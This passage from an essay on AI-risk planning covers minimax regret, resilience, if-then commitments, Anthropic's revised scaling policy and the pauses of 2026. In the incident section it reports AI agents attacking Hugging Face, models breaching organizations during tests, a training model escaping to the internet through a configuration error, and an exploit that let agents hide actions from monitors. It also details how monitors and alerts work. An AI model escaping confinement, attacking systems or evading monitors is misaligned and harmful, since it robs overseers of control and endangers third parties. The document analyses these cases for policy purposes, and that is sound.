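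An adaptive plan should produce revisions like that one, but sea-level rise is unusually easy to plan for because it is slow, anyone can measure it, and it doesn't react to the plan. The agency could make a 15-year correction because it still had 27 years left.

### Regret, and the futures on the list

Planners who can't assign probabilities to possible futures still need a rule for choosing a plan. One of the best known is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A plan's regret in a given future is how far its result falls short of the best result any of the plans would achieve in that future. Planners using the rule choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

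The payoffs below are invented. Under the fixed roadmap, planners commit to its steps now, while under flexible preparation they build up monitoring, skills and emergency powers and wait for warning signs. "No takeoff" means AI progress levels off.

| Plan | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | No takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roadmap | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Flexible preparation | 75 | 45 | 75 | 25 |
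| No preparation | 30 | 5 | 100 | 60 |

In a slow takeoff the best payoff is 90, so the three plans have regrets of 0, 15 and 60. Their regrets are 35, 0 and 40 in a fast takeoff, and 40, 25 and 0 with no takeoff. Flexible preparation, the second plan, has the smallest maximum regret, at 25, although it is the best plan only in a fast takeoff.

Another possible scenario is a hidden takeoff, in which a secret project reaches superintelligence and no warning sign appears. Inspections are already in place under the fixed roadmap, so it scores 60. The other two plans score 0 and have a regret of 60. With this scenario included, the largest regret is 40 for the fixed roadmap and 60 for each of the other plans, so the fixed roadmap ranks first.

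The rule ignores how likely the hidden takeoff is, so a one-in-a-million possibility would reverse the choice just as easily. Not needing probabilities is supposed to be the rule's advantage, but here it is a weakness. A planner who used probabilities, and thought the original three futures equally likely, would switch to the fixed roadmap only if the hidden takeoff had a chance above about 16%. A planner who follows the rule still makes a judgment about likelihood when choosing which futures to include as columns.

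### What to prepare now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They favour measures that would help under many views of AI, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and using AI to find software flaws before attackers do. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a single failure or theft would then do enormous damage.

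Resilience is good advice for most of the harms seen so far. If criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital can restore its backups and other hospitals can repair the same flaw. But recovery requires survivors who are still in control. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about superintelligence, resilience gives no protection against a disaster that nobody can undo. They reply that drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Both points are correct, so neither side can settle the matter without some forecast.

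MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect an intelligence explosion, so they ask which preparations can wait until AI can help with them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say there is little point in spending more now on searching for new drugs by hand if machines will soon do it far faster. They would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later too, though they want a few people to learn about it. Other work can't wait, for several reasons:

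- Some dangers come early. A group might use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.
- Some work takes years whatever machines can do. Governments negotiate treaties slowly, and a politician who knows nothing about AI can't learn everything in a week.
- Precedents last. The last major agreement on outer space has stood for nearly 60 years.
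- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the last reason with the United States and China. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so both could gain by agreeing now to share. Once one has won, it would have nothing to gain from such a deal. The argument assumes that the winner would keep its word, and they admit that it is very hard to make such a promise credible.

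Some of their other suggestions are much more ordinary. Rules often prevent American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters from using the best AI models available to the public, and changing those rules would help in almost any crisis.

The advice relies on an order of events, but not on a date for superintelligence. If a machine that could seize a country arrived at the same time as one that could prevent the seizure, there would be less reason to start early. Forecasting an order is probably easier than forecasting a date. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a good reason for their ordering, which is that it should be easier for AI to help powerful people take over than to take over against everyone's will.

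### Promises with a condition attached

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated warning sign appears. Karnofsky argued for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, a company might promise that if its model could help an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction, it will not release the model until it can stop users from getting that help. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can agree on such a promise, because it requires little of them if the sign never appears.

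Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. By the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve had published a policy.

Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he helped METR develop the idea for these policies in 2023 partly to create pressure inside companies. If a company has declared that training a certain model is unsafe without certain protections, its staff should work hard to have those protections ready. He thought this required only a promise that would be embarrassing to break, not an ironclad one.

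On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3.0. The company abandoned many earlier commitments, as Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers.

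GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's two main reasons for changing its policy. Anthropic argued that the risk to the world depends on all the leading developers, and that if it stopped alone, less responsible companies would take the lead. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

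Both problems were foreseeable in 2023. A stress test of the original promise would have included a future in which rivals carry on, which is the first case where the promise fails. The second problem was a conflict of interest, because Anthropic had to monitor the signpost and also stood to lose customers if it switched plans. The Environment Agency has no such conflict when it reports that the Thames is rising.

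Critics were angry anyway, because people had relied on the promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees repeatedly told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments, argued for the change and now prefers ambitious goals to specific promises.

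According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a page on LessWrong, part of Anthropic's old promise survives in an appendix, which requires the company to delay development in some circumstances until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a lead. In the page's imagined scenario, the lead is two months, so the promise would delay development by two months at most.

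The new goals have produced at least one clear result. In February Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding holes in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to match all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them, and the company had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October. This improved safety, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and missing it would not have obliged the company to stop anything.

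### The pauses of 2026

Between July and December, AI companies slowed or stopped some of their own work several times. An if-then commitment is meant to prompt action on a warning before harm occurs, so it matters whether the companies acted before or after any harm.

| Action in 2026 | What came first | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (July–August) | Its agents attack Hugging Face; a new model may have critical cyber abilities | After |
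| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments (by August) | Its models breach three organizations during tests | After |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model in training reaches the internet | After an escape, before any serious harm that OpenAI reported from it |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (autumn) | The model needs more time to meet safety standards | Before release |
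| Anthropic moves its next training run from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | Before |

The July attack reached Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI quickly stopped its leading models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause and reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the attack that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

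Anthropic described its own summer pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had already disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

One part of OpenAI's response does resemble an if-then commitment. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. On 7 August, before its model Astra was on sale, the company decided that Astra might have reached that level and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. But the decision came weeks after a different model had attacked Hugging Face, so nobody can tell how much effect the threshold would have had by itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then.

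An incident in September went better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped training its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to search for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI fixed them. Training restarted on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

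Since then, OpenAI has moved closer to acting in advance. It now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the same approach.

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, is the clearest case of a company slowing down before harm occurs. The company postponed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the time to protect its models from theft and to move more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said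 no incident had prompted the delay. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

That delay was not an if-then commitment either, because Anthropic decided it needed more time without having announced beforehand which sign would cause a delay. Outsiders therefore can't predict when it will delay again, or check whether it ignored a sign that should have caused a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by that date. The framework may contain a firmer rule.

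A pause may cost companies less than they fear. In the LessWrong scenario, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day during a pause. When the real delay was announced, its shares rose roughly 7%, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But a six-week delay that a company chooses costs much less than an open-ended stop while its rivals carry on, and one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of either.

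### When the warning comes too late

Every plan that waits for a signpost needs enough time between the warning and the harm to carry out its response. In September, OpenAI took less than 20 minutes to notice an escape and start examining it, and 11 days to repair its systems. A legislature usually takes months or years to pass a law. In a hard takeoff lasting only days, a company might still switch off a training run, but it would not have time to redesign its security, and a new law would come too late.

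Even a quick human response can be too slow. When OpenAI replayed the July attack through its newer monitors, the first alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. If machines acted 100 times as fast, 30 hours would shrink to 18 minutes, and the breach would happen before the staff's 30 minutes were over.

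One reply is to act earlier. If capability keeps doubling at a constant rate, and a response takes several doublings, the switching point has to be

dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time / doubling time)

If a response to dangerous AI takes a year and capability doubles every 12 months, people have to act when AI has reached half the dangerous level. If capability doubles every three months, they have to act at one sixteenth of that level, and if it doubles monthly, at about one four-thousandth. The warning signs may be too faint to see that early, and the politicians who must act on them will look foolish if the danger never comes. Acting this early also assumes that planners know roughly where the dangerous level is and can recognize something so far below it.

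Another way to act earlier is to require developers to show that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, continues on any leading model. This removes the need for a warning sign, but it assumes that someone can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Mowshowitz, who has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory, doesn't know how to write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

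Another option is to slow AI development, so that the same warning gives more time to act. This works only if the major developers slow down together, or if those who don't are far behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that rules in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If that is right, the United States could start without waiting for a treaty. The argument assumes that Chinese companies depend heavily on American work, and it does little to settle whether slowing down would make AI safer, which remains in dispute.

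So far the voluntary steps are small. Anthropic is trying out Amodei's waiting period between model generations, but for 14 days instead of the proposed 60 to 90. For a company that takes six months to produce each generation, that adds at most 8% to the time. Making every company wait longer would require a law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Slowing AI through such institutions therefore means starting well before the danger is obvious, so this reply depends partly on the first one.

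MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers improve algorithms now, less room for improvement will remain when machines take over the research, and the fastest stretch may be slower. This works only if the total possible improvement is limited and today's work uses up a good part of it. If either assumption is wrong, starting sooner brings the danger forward with no benefit. They also want people to agree now on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that people don't keep waiting because progress is gradual.

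The remaining option is to let machines respond. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Its monitors already check a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The monitors run on the same kind of hardware as the models they monitor, so they could speed up along with them.

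Automation depends on monitors that detect what matters and that the monitored models can't evade. In October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

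The current system also leaves the decision to stop with people. A fully automatic stop would save the half hour, but every false alarm would halt expensive work, and the company would be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive. The company would also have to rely on one AI system's judgment of another when it had the least time to check that judgment.
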